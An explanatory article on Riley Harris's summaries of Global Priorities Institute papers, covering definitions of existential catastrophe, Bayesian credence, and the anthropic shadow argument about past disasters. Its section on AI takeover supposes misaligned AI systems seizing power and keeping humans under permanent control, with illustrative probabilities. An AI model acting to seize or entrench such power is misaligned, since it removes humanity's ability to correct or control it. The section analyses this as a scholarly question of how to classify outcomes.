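# Riley Harris's summaries of Global Priorities Institute papers on existential catastrophe and anthropic reasoning

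## Riley Harris, the Global Priorities Institute and the ideas the papers assume

From 2018 to 2025, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at the University of Oxford studied how people can do the most good. Some of its papers concern existential catastrophe, which is roughly an event about as bad for the long-run future as premature human extinction, or worse, and existential risk, which is the risk of such an event. Others concern anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer, or from one's place among observers. The two subjects overlap because a catastrophe that had killed everyone would have left nobody to record it, and the number of people who will ever live depends on whether an existential catastrophe occurs. Riley Harris, a philosopher who worked at GPI as a research assistant, wrote plain-language summaries of several of the papers.

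Five GPI papers address these questions. In "Concepts of existential catastrophe", Hilary Greaves asks how to define the term. In "Dispelling the anthropic shadow", Teruji Thomas asks whether life's survival distorts the historical record of disasters. Harris summarised the other three. In "Doomsday rings twice", Andreas Mogensen treats the apparent importance of people now alive as evidence about extinction. Thomas argues in "Simulation expectation" that we probably live in a computer simulation, and David Thorstad disputes in "High risk, low reward" that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable. Greaves's and Thorstad's papers and "Simulation expectation" appeared in philosophy journals, while "Dispelling the anthropic shadow" and "Doomsday rings twice" remained working papers on GPI's final publication list.

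### The institute and its summaries

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in January 2018 with £2 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* page. (The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources.) GPI first focused on longtermism, which its *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* describes as roughly the idea that the most cost-effective ways to do good are those that influence the very far future, thousands or even millions of years ahead. By then GPI had 15 full-time researchers. It later worked across philosophy, economics and psychology, held 20 academic workshops, and ran a predoctoral programme for economists. GPI closed at the end of July 2025 and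 left its papers and research agendas online.

Few people outside universities read GPI's academic papers. GPI began posting shorter versions on the EA Forum in April 2022, starting with Greaves and William MacAskill's "The case for strong longtermism" and Mogensen's "Moral demands and the far future". That November, forum member Jack Malde, posting as JKM (2022), argued for such summaries in *Mini summaries of GPI papers*, on the grounds that many people lack the time or desire to read academic papers whose findings still bear on what they should do. He thought even GPI's summaries were rather long for this purpose, and wrote his own in bullet points. One reader replied that he had wanted to read GPI papers but had never opened one because they looked "big and academic".

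### Harris's work and the blog

Harris took a bachelor's degree in economics and a research master's in philosophy at the University of Adelaide, and by July 2022 he was supporting research at GPI. He explains in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value* (2022) that his master's thesis was about when information is worth having for someone unsure which theory of rational choice is correct. He found some mathematical conditions but was "pretty sceptical" that they apply to real decisions. He also said he often found it hard to see the direct use of any single piece of theoretical research.

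He then became a doctoral student at Oxford. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $65,000 for a blog summarising and communicating ideas from global priorities research, as part of its effort to grow the community working on global catastrophic risks. Harris launched the blog, Million Year View, on 4 September 2023. In *Announcing Million Year View* (2023), he promised summaries of research on existential risk, artificial intelligence, decision theory, cash transfers, forecasting and attitudes to longtermism.

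In April 2026 the newsletter directory Reletter listed the blog as weekly but counted only 17 issues, the newest about a year old. That issue is about whether AI systems could introspect on their own potential consciousness. The three before it are about GPI papers that Harris had already summarised, on the scope of longtermism, the simulation argument and the singularity hypothesis (the idea that machines might rapidly become far more intelligent than people). The blog is therefore at least partly a second outlet for the institute's summaries.

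### Which summaries Harris wrote

At least nine GPI summaries name Harris as their writer. Eight have a date on the EA Forum:

- "Are we living at the hinge of history?" (William MacAskill), 13 March 2023
- "Longtermist institutional reform" (Tyler M. John and MacAskill), 13 March 2023
- "When should an effective altruist donate?" (MacAskill), 4 July 2023
- "High risk, low reward" (Thorstad), 12 September 2023
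- "Simulation expectation" (Thomas), 27 September 2023
- "The scope of longtermism" (Thorstad), 18 December 2023
- "In defence of fanaticism" (Hayden Wilkinson), 9 May 2024
- "Against the singularity hypothesis" (Thorstad), 22 May 2024
- "Doomsday rings twice" (Mogensen), undated

Others summarised some of the same work. Forum member Noah Varley, for example, posted separate summaries of the papers on fanaticism and the singularity in early 2024, a few months before Harris's appeared.

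GPI's account posted the abstract and introduction of Greaves's paper on existential catastrophe on 9 November 2023, and those of Thomas's paper on the anthropic shadow on 16 October 2024. Both posts keep the author's first person, and neither title contains the word "summary". They are easy to mistake for Harris's summaries because the EA Forum index lists Harris's signed summaries under the same account, but Harris wrote neither text.

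GPI's own records also suggest that Harris did not write summaries of Greaves's paper or Thomas's paper on the anthropic shadow. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summaries of GPI's working papers* page lists 15 summaries and includes neither paper, but this is weak evidence because the page also omits two summaries that Harris did sign, on doomsday and on the singularity. The institute's publication list is more complete. It marks 18 papers with the word "Summary", including all nine that Harris summarized, but does not mark Greaves's paper or Thomas's. The arguments of those two papers, and the wording of the posts about them, are Greaves's and Thomas's alone.

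### How he works

Each summary covers one paper. Harris sets out the main argument, often as numbered premises, and then the objections its author considers. He uses few symbols and works through a simple case where a number would help. In the hinge of history summary, for example, he shows that a dollar invested at 5% a year grows to about $17,000 in 200 years. He puts the more technical points in footnotes.

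Harris also keeps his own opinions out of the summaries. In 2023, a reader of the summary on when to donate objected that MacAskill's paper dated from 2019, before ChatGPT and before the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose fall changed many people's expectations about charitable funding. The reader also said that one figure, $100 raised for every dollar given to the charity Giving What We Can, came from an old evaluation and that the current estimate was $30. Harris replied that "the post has to reflect the content of the paper", added the year, and said he would deal with the figure. The summaries are therefore best read as reports of each paper's argument at the time of writing. Harris gives his own views in the comments, where he told a critic of Thorstad's singularity paper, for instance, that he did not find a rival analysis of economic growth a convincing reply.

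Readers also caught errors. One pointed out that the hinge of history summary had "trillion" where it should have had "million", and Harris, posting as rileyharris, replied that the version on GPI's website now had the right word. The doomsday summary still has a similar error. Its main text gives the number of people born so far as about 60 billion, but a footnote gives it as 60 million. The footnote's final percentage is correct only with billions, so the error is in the wording and doesn't affect the argument.

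### Credence, odds and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks it is slightly more likely than not to rain tomorrow might have a credence of 60% that it will. The papers on catastrophe are largely about what credences people should have in events that have never happened, and how evidence should change those credences.

The simplest way to handle such changes is to turn a credence into odds. A credence of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4: one chance for the hypothesis against four chances for its rivals. On receiving evidence, one multiplies the odds by a single number, the Bayes factor, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

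new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ its probability if the hypothesis is false)

Harris illustrates the idea with two people holding hands. People who are not a couple sometimes hold hands, but couples do it more often, so seeing it should raise an onlooker's credence that the two are a couple. With invented numbers, suppose the onlooker's credence starts at 20% and she thinks couples are eight times as likely to be holding hands. Odds of 1 to 4 become 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, and her credence rises to 67%.

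Bayes factors also give a scale for the strength of evidence. In a footnote to the hinge of history summary on GPI's website, Harris calculates that raising a credence from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomised controlled trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a factor of about 3, so he concludes that the evidence would have to be some 3 million times as strong as one such trial. This comparison is easy to misread, because the factors for independent pieces of evidence multiply. Fifteen such trials, all pointing the same way, would have a combined factor of more than 14 million. Very low starting credences are therefore easier to raise than the comparison suggests, provided that independent evidence is available.

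Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 10 lives. An existential catastrophe could prevent an enormous number of future lives, so even a tiny change in its probability may have a large expected value.

Following expected value can lead to conclusions that are hard to accept. In the summary of Wilkinson's paper, Harris imagines a donor with £1,500 who can fund either mosquito nets, which would very likely save a life, or a project to create simulated minds, which is probably physically impossible. Suppose the gift raises the project's chance of success by one in a trillion, and success would mean a quadrillion good lives. The expected value is then 1,000 lives, against about one for the nets. Philosophers call the willingness to follow expected value in such cases fanaticism. Wilkinson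 defends it, while many others take the example as a reason to doubt that expected value should settle every choice.

### Reference classes and the two sampling assumptions

People usually assign a probability to a single case by treating it as one of a group, called a reference class. Harris uses the example of a smoker who knows that one in fifteen smokers develops lung cancer and so puts his own chance at 1 in 15. If a genetic test then shows that he carries a gene associated with the disease, that figure is too low for him. A reference class is a good guide only when it reflects nearly all the relevant evidence one has.

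Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from one's own membership in a group of observers. There are two competing rules for doing this. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were drawn at random from all the actual observers in their reference class. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that one's existence favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. Harris explains both in plain words, without using either name.

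A made-up case shows how they differ. A fair coin toss determines how many people will ever exist, ten for heads and a hundred for tails, and each person is numbered in order of birth. One of them knows all this but does not yet know her number.

Under SSA she starts with even odds, since the coin is fair. She then learns that she is number 7, which has a chance of 1 in 10 after heads and 1 in 100 after tails. The Bayes factor is therefore 10 in favour of heads, and her credence in the smaller population rises to 91%.

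Under SIA she instead starts with odds of 10 to 1 on tails, before seeing her number, because tails would produce ten times as many people. Learning that she is number 7 favours heads by the same factor of 10, so she ends at even odds. In general, if one hypothesis has *k* times as many observers as the other, SIA multiplies its odds by *k*, and finding oneself at an early position that exists on both hypotheses divides them by *k*.

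The result under SSA also depends on the choice of reference class. If the woman counted only the first ten people as her class, her chance of being number 7 would be 1 in 10 whichever way the coin fell, so she would learn nothing about the coin from her number. There is no agreed rule for choosing the class, and a conclusion that depends on one choice is weaker for it.

Both assumptions have odd results. SSA lets a person draw confident conclusions about a coin toss from her own birth number. SIA makes her 91% sure of tails before she has seen any number, just because she exists, and larger populations can bring her arbitrarily close to certainty. Defenders of SIA reply that anyone would be remarkably lucky to be among the only observers in existence, so a world with more observers deserves more credence from the start. The standard book on the subject, Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002),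 has two chapters on the support for SSA and another on its paradoxes. Bostrom discusses SIA in a chapter called "Invalid objections against the doomsday argument". According to the doomsday argument, an early place in human history is evidence that the history will be short.

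## What counts as an existential catastrophe

Two people can agree on how likely every possible future is and still give different probabilities of existential catastrophe if they define the term differently. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) examines the main definitions, based on extinction, lost value, lost expected value and lost potential. Greaves prefers one of them but says her arguments are often far from conclusive. She mainly wants people to be clear about which definition they are using.

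### Extinction

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species, is too broad. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, at the latest when the universe can no longer support life, and this would be catastrophic only if it happened early. The survival of the species itself also matters less than it seems, because humans might evolve into another species or give way to enhanced descendants or AI. This need not be bad if the successors are as intelligent and as capable of feeling as humans are.

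Greaves therefore tries defining existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. "Earth-originating" includes descendants who have left Earth and excludes unrelated aliens, whose survival would not make up for the loss. But this definition is still too narrow, because a vast amount of welfare could be lost even if humanity survived. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, a small remnant of humanity might live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to rule the world permanently, leaving most future people with very poor lives. Extreme climate change might greatly reduce the number of people Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer.

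Greaves uses premature extinction as a benchmark and counts anything about as bad, or worse, as an existential catastrophe. The remaining definitions differ in their measure of badness.

### Value lost in fact

One option is to define an existential catastrophe ex post, as an event that actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value as what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly.

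Trivial acts can have enormous consequences, which is a problem for ex post definitions of existential catastrophe. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road. The delay changes who later meets and has children, and a century later one of the resulting descendants sets up a permanent world dictatorship. An ex post definition would count helping the stranger as an existential catastrophe, because it judges events by their actual outcomes.

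Greaves thinks this is odd but perhaps acceptable. Nobody could have foreseen the result, and refusing to help was just as likely to lead to disaster, so it doesn't follow that anyone should spend resources on preventing such acts. She also considers counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths in a tsunami are part of the tsunami. That would exclude the road crossing, but also extinction, because most of the value lost through extinction lies in the centuries that would have followed. Another option is to count only reasonably predictable losses, but she says it may then be more natural to judge events ex ante, by how they change what one could expect.

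### Expected value, conditioning and imaging

The ex ante approach defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Expected value depends on probabilities, so the definition has to specify whose probabilities to use and what it means for an event to change them.

Greaves uses evidential probabilities, which are roughly the credences that a person's evidence supports. She can't simply ask whether those credences fall after the event. If everyone dies, nobody is left to have credences. If a dictatorship secretly makes itself permanent, people may go on reasonably hoping for its fall. She therefore asks what the expected value would be on the supposition that the event happens. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

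expected value now − expected value supposing C > α × (expected value now − expected value supposing immediate, painless extinction)

Here α is the "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% but says that 50% would also be reasonable.

There are two ways to suppose that C happens. Conditioning discards every possible world in which C doesn't happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest, as you would if you learned that C had happened. Imaging instead moves the probability of each world without C to the worlds that would be most likely to result if C happened there, with the earlier history held fixed.

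An invented example shows the difference. The future is worth 100 if humanity is safe and 0 if it is doomed, and the credence in doom is 10%. A harmless warning sign has a 90% chance of appearing if humanity is doomed and a 10% chance if it is safe.

| Kind of world | Value | Probability at first | After conditioning on the sign | After imaging on the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed, sign appears | 0 | 9% | 50% | 10% |
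| Doomed, no sign | 0 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Safe, sign appears | 100 | 9% | 50% | 90% |
| Safe, no sign | 100 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| **Expected value** | | **90** | **50** | **90** |

Conditioning on the sign cuts the expected value from 90 to 50, because the sign is strong evidence of doom, but imaging leaves it at 90, because the sign doesn't cause doom. So the sign counts as a catastrophe only under conditioning, and only if a 44% loss is enough. That loss falls just short of Greaves's lower threshold, but the loss from a more reliable sign would exceed even the higher one. If the sign appeared 99% of the time in doomed worlds and 1% of the time in safe ones, conditioning would cut the expected value to about 8, a loss of 91%, while imaging would still leave it at 90.

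Greaves gives the example of a dictatorship that has used AI to make itself permanent, which only its inner circle knows. If everyone else later found out, the discovery would be terrible news, but the disaster happened when the dictators took over. The discovery tends to count as a second existential catastrophe under conditioning, but it doesn't under imaging. Philosophers use the same distinction in Newcomb's problem, where taking only one of two boxes is evidence that a predictor has already put money in it, but doesn't cause the money to be there.

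Greaves prefers imaging for this reason, though she admits that conditioning might do no practical harm here. Both methods share another problem. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, supposing in 2023 that it began doesn't change the probabilities, because they already take it into account. It seems to follow that the takeover was not a catastrophe. One answer is to use the probabilities from just before the takeover. Greaves also notes that Bayesian accounts of scientific evidence have the same problem with evidence that is already known, and she expects that a solution to that problem would work for this one.

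Objective chances would avoid some of these difficulties, since the chance of escaping a dictatorship can be near zero whether or not anyone knows it. They would have to be like the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy put at "somewhere between one out of three and even". They can't come from fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future always had a chance of 1. But chances like Kennedy's depend on whether the world is described in terms of, for example, biology, psychology or political science, and it isn't clear which level of description should decide. Greaves finds evidential probabilities simpler.

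A reader of Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, which discusses a similar definition, raised a different worry. A small chance of something enormously valuable can make up most of the expected value. For example, a future with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worth a million, and otherwise worth 100, has an expected value of about 1,100. An event that removed that chance would destroy about 91% of the expected value but would almost certainly not change how things turned out. The reader doubted that such an event was a catastrophe. Greaves's definition can accommodate this doubt because it lets people who reject expected value use another ex ante measure, though they must then specify which one.

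### Loss of potential

Most writers on existential risk refer to humanity's potential instead. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). His later version refers to potential "for desirable future development". Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

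Greaves argues that what counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what "potential" means. If it means the value of the best future still possible, hardly any event would reduce it, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would leave the best future open, but it would still be a disaster. Ord seems to agree, since he says his definition includes cases with "some remote chance of recovery".

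Potential might instead mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. This definition leaves out the most worrying cases, such as a permanent dictatorship, which is a catastrophe largely because people would not act as well as they could. The last option Greaves considers is to weight every future by its probability, which is just expected value. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, adds nothing, and that leaving the word out is less confusing.

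### Permanence and its opposite

Greaves's preferred definition uses expected value, evidential probabilities and imaging, and requires the loss to be permanent. She adds the permanence condition to exclude an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, who are tortured throughout their lives and have no descendants. Life returns to normal after 2200. The total loss could be as great as in extinction, but nobody studying real risks is worried about cases like this.

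A purely descriptive definition would go further and use no value terms. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that this might have advantages, for instance in scientific settings that discourage talk of values. Greaves is doubtful, and notes that the only purely descriptive definitions so far are about extinction, which is too narrow.

Ord and Cotton-Barratt call the opposite of an existential catastrophe an existential eucatastrophe. This is an event that raises expected value by about as much as humanity's whole future was worth before, or more. The origin of life may have been one, and successful "friendly" AI might be another. If people overthrew the dictatorship that had only a 1% chance of falling, one could say that a eucatastrophe had followed a catastrophe.

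### AI takeover and replacement

Suppose a government uses AI to take over the world and its rule looks permanent. Under an ex post definition, nobody can yet say whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe, because the regime might fall. If the regime has a 99% chance of lasting, there is a 99% chance that the takeover is an existential catastrophe. Under an ex ante definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens, and remains one even if the regime collapses ten years later.

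On Greaves's account, a future's value depends on how much welfare it contains, whoever brings it about. Human extinction therefore need not be a catastrophe if intelligent, sentient machines replace us and flourish. It need not be one even if the machines feel nothing, provided that they create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Ord's examples of dystopias that people might choose include replacing ourselves with "machines incapable of feeling". The two views are compatible if such machines would create nothing else of value.

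These distinctions can change an estimate of AI risk a great deal. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a rough guess of 25% for the chance of literal human extinction if misaligned AI systems seized power. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of such a takeover is 20%, and that after one there is a 45% chance that humans survive under permanent AI control and a 30% chance that they eventually regain power. The future is worth 100 if humans keep or regain control. If they don't, it is worth either 0 or 100, depending on what the AI systems are like.

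| What counts as the catastrophe | AI future is worthless | AI systems are sentient and their future is as good |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by the takeover | 5% | 5% |
| Premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life | 5% | 0% |
| Loss of over half the future's value, ex post | 14% | 0% |
| Loss of over half the future's expected value, ex ante | 20% | 0% |

The ex post figure in the worthless case is 14% because 70% of takeovers are permanent. The ex ante figure is 20% because every takeover, including those that humans later reverse, cuts expected value from 86 to 30, a loss of 65%. With a threshold of 90% instead of 50%, the takeover itself would not count, although a later event that ended the last hope of recovery still could. The credences about what happens to humans are the same throughout the table.

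Published estimates often combine or confuse these outcomes. The survey of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered its general version, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Both numbers combine extinction with disempowerment. They are also not quite probabilities of existential catastrophe in Greaves's sense, because humans could lose power, or die out, while the future remained very good. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and allow that disempowered humans might remain materially prosperous. People could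 reasonably give the three outcomes different probabilities and disagree about which are catastrophes.

Ord's estimate of one in six is for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, which includes unrecovered collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports it as the probability of human extinction by 2100. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, say the media repeatedly make this mistake. The mistake overstates the extinction risk Ord claimed, though his single total doesn't show by how much.

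### If extinction is not enormously bad

Greaves's benchmark works only if premature extinction is itself enormously bad. That follows easily from a total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare, because extinction prevents so many future lives. It is less clear on other views.

On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing. The value at stake in a sudden extinction would then be the remaining lives of people already alive, which is far less than if future generations counted. A plague that killed most living people could therefore destroy a large enough fraction of that value to count as an existential catastrophe, even if humanity later fully recovered.

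Views that give much more weight to suffering than to happiness cause a more serious problem. If the future would contain so much suffering that immediate, painless extinction would be an improvement, the right-hand side of Greaves's inequality is negative. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of zero, which is greater than a negative number, so every harmless event would count as an existential catastrophe. The same could happen for someone who thinks the harm humans do to animals outweighs the value of human lives.

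The problem can arise without a special focus on suffering. In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi suggest that there may be a limit to how good the future can be but almost certainly no limit to how bad. If so, preventing extinction could generally make the future worse in expectation.

Greaves states her assumption and says that people who reject it would need a different benchmark, which she leaves to others. She expects them to want one, since someone who doubts that extinction would be very bad may still think that permanent totalitarianism would be. So her definition can't provide a neutral term for people who disagree about the value of human survival.

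### Contested values in the definition

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to building value into the definition at all. They argue that the field's standard definitions grew out of total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism, the view that exploring posthuman ways of living is valuable. Most people hold none of these views. On Bostrom's account, for example, failing to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe, so a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

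Cremer and Kemp also find broader definitions unsatisfactory. Ord leaves "potential" open and proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then decide together what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't identify threats to our potential without some idea of what it is. They also object that leaving "value" undefined can hide a researcher's moral assumptions, and that nobody has said how large or how certain the loss must be. They would separate the study of how catastrophes and extinction might happen from the ethics of extinction and the ethics of different kinds of society.

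Greaves doesn't discuss Cremer and Kemp's criticism, but her paper partly answers it. She suggests keeping the concept evaluative and using it to pick out events, such as a permanent AI-backed dictatorship, which researchers can then study in less value-laden terms. This is close to the separation that Cremer and Kemp want. She also gives a formula with an explicit threshold, but argues that the threshold should stay vague because the concept is vague. That is reasonable for a philosophical definition, but a published probability means little unless someone chooses a number for the threshold.

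She also argues that removing values from the definition wouldn't remove the disagreement. People would either agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are, or agree on how bad they are but disagree about which events count. She sees no clear advantage in either. For risk estimates, though, the descriptive approach has a practical advantage, because two forecasters with opposed values can compare their probabilities that all humans will die by 2100, but not their probabilities of losing most of the future's value.

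What counts as the extinction of humanity depends on what "humanity" means, and Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that this often depends on what we value about humans. Someone who values human biology would say that humanity had ended if digital minds replaced us, while someone who values intelligence and feeling might say that it had survived. A forecaster can avoid this dispute by asking only about *Homo sapiens*, but then replacement by flourishing descendants counts as extinction, just as the end of all intelligent life does.

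## Whether our survival hides past dangers

Scientists estimate how often asteroids hit Earth or supervolcanoes erupt by looking for traces of past events. But nobody could find traces of a catastrophe that had wiped out their ancestors. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that the worst natural disasters therefore look rarer than they are. They called the part of history that nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow". Thomas accepts that nobody could observe it but denies that this biases the estimates.

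### The case for a hidden danger

Ćirković and colleagues start with a single eruption on the scale of the one at Toba, Indonesia, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people some 74,000 years ago. If such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it, then out of 100 possible histories, 50 have no eruption, 5 have an eruption that humans survive, and 45 end in extinction. People remain in 55 histories, and only 5 of these, or 1 in 11, contain an eruption. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. Ćirković used an earlier version of this model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

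The gap widens as the event becomes deadlier. People could never find an event in their past that nobody could survive, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates of such events based on history. They apply this to particle colliders. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had argued that colliders were very unlikely to trigger a collapse of the vacuum, which would destroy Earth, because cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for 4.5 billion years without triggering one. Ćirković and colleagues reply that we would find Earth intact however dangerous such collisions were. The physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom had already warned against this kind of reassurance in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005).

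The claim applies only to hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. These include impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and very strong solar flares. The claim mostly does not apply to a collision with a black hole, because astronomers can estimate that risk from what they know about our part of the galaxy.

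### Thomas's supervolcano model

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) extends the example to a long series of generations, with one person in each. An eruption occurs before each generation with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack lives in generation n, where n is large. He knows Q, can see from the rocks how many eruptions there have been, and wants to estimate P.

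Suppose that P is 0.5 and Q is 0.2. The possible outcomes for a single generation are:

| Outcome | Chance | Share of surviving histories |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 50% | 5 in 6 |
| Eruption, life survives | 10% | 1 in 6 |
| Eruption, life ends | 40% | None |

Eruptions happen half the time, but only one surviving history in six contains an eruption in a given generation. Thomas thinks it would be a mistake for Jack to triple the frequency he finds to correct for this. Jack is trying to infer P from the record, and the table only shows what record to expect when P is already known.

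To do that, he has to compare how probable his evidence would be under different values of P. The chance of surviving n generations with k eruptions in a given order is

(PQ)^k (1 − P)^(n−k) = Q^k × P^k (1 − P)^(n−k)

Each eruption that life survives contributes a factor of PQ, and each quiet generation contributes a factor of 1 − P. Q^k is the same for every value of P, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The rest is the formula for a coin that lands heads k times in n flips, where P is the chance of heads. It is highest when P equals k/n, the observed frequency, and the peak narrows as n grows. So Jack should estimate P just as he would from a record with no deaths in it.

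For example, suppose Jack finds two eruptions in 12 generations, and compares a P of 1/6 with a P of 1/2. Surviving that long is about 82 times as probable if P is 1/6. Among histories with survivors, however, a record with two eruptions is about 4.5 times as probable if P is 1/2, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Dividing 82 by 4.5 leaves a factor of about 18 in favour of 1/6, which is also what two heads in 12 coin flips would give. Thomas compares looking only at the second effect to base-rate neglect, the mistake of judging whether a patient is ill from a test result without considering how common the disease is.

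Ćirković and colleagues also extend their model to a series of disasters, using a formula with the same structure as the one above. If every value of P is equally likely at first, as they assume, the formula gives the same estimate of P as an unselected record would. Surviving histories are still unrepresentative of all histories, but this doesn't bias Jack's estimate if he also takes into account that he survived.

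The same reasoning works when every eruption is fatal. If P were 1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 generations would be about 1 in 23,000, so surviving that long is strong evidence that P is lower. Estimating P as exactly zero would probably be too low, but so would estimating the chance of heads as zero after 1,000 tails in a row.

### Whether survival counts as evidence

All of this depends on treating survival as evidence. The natural objection is that Jack could not have found anything else. Thomas replies with the example of Sarah, who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, which tells her little about smaller fish. But if someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes would be good evidence that there are no small ones. Sarah couldn't have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone doesn't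 settle what her catch shows.

Thomas then imagines Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies Earth and could have found that life there had ended. Instead, she finds the same record as Jack, and she should estimate P from the frequency of eruptions. If Jack and Jill share all their information about Earth, they differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why that should affect what they think about volcanoes.

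The economist Philip Trammell gives a simpler example in the EA Forum discussion of Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a post that links to Thomas's paper. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is either 1/2 or 1/10, and the two are equally likely at first. Out of 1,000 worlds, half of each kind, 250 of the more dangerous ones and 450 of the safer ones would survive the first year. For the survivors, the probability of the higher risk therefore falls from 50% to about 36% (250 out of 700). If the anthropic shadow completely hid the risk, that probability would stay at 50%.

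Toby Crisford had reached much the same conclusion as Thomas in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022). He imagines a game of Russian roulette with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If surviving were no evidence about which gun you had, you should be willing to switch guns for a second round. But people who switch survive both rounds only about once in 1,000 games, while people who keep the same gun survive both about half the time.

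A commenter, Jonas Moss, objected that people should take their own existence as given, since they can never observe a world without themselves. He dropped the objection after the discussion of roulette. He said it would be incoherent to treat survival as certain when learning about a risk but uncertain when deciding whether to take it again.

Another forum member, Will Howard, objected that ordinary updating could lead to bad decisions. In his example, Jack draws balls from a jar and dies if he draws a red one. After many rounds, he can either draw again or accept a fixed 10% risk of death. Anyone who gets this far has seen no red balls, so Jack will always conclude that red is rare and draw again, even if it isn't. Jill plays practice rounds in which red is harmless, so she can find out if red is common. Howard thought that Jack should therefore stick to his initial estimate. He then wrote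 a simulation, found that ordinary updating was Jack's best strategy, and withdrew the objection. The strategy works because players with safer jars are more likely to survive to the decision, in exactly the proportion that ordinary updating assumes.

The writer Scott Alexander asked how this fits with the usual explanation of why Earth is so suitable for life, which is that observers can only find themselves on habitable planets. Trammell replied that our survival is evidence that Earth is hospitable, both in its atmosphere and in how rarely supervolcanoes erupt, but not evidence that other planets are.

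### Other planets and narrow reference classes

These arguments don't settle whether to reason by the self-sampling assumption (SSA) or by the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours hypotheses with more observers. Thomas imagines someone who doesn't yet know who he is. If that person matches his credences to the known chances, and his existence gives him no evidence, then learning who he is will shift his credence towards worlds with fewer people. In the volcano case, life ends early in those worlds. SIA can cancel this shift.

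Thomas avoids relying on SIA. He thinks that in ordinary situations, where people know who they are, they should match their credences to known chances, whatever this implies for people who don't know who they are. A committed supporter of SSA could reject this. But as Lukas Finnveden points out in the forum discussion, Jack and Jill would still agree under SSA if they used the same reference class. Any difference from the ordinary estimate would affect Jill too, although her existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes.

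Unlike Thomas, Finnveden works through a case with many inhabited planets, using Trammell's numbers. If there is one planet and life can last at most two years, someone in the second year should put 36% on the higher risk under both SSA and SIA. With two planets that face the same level of risk, SIA still gives 36%, but SSA gives about 39%. With a very large number of planets, the SSA figure approaches 41%.

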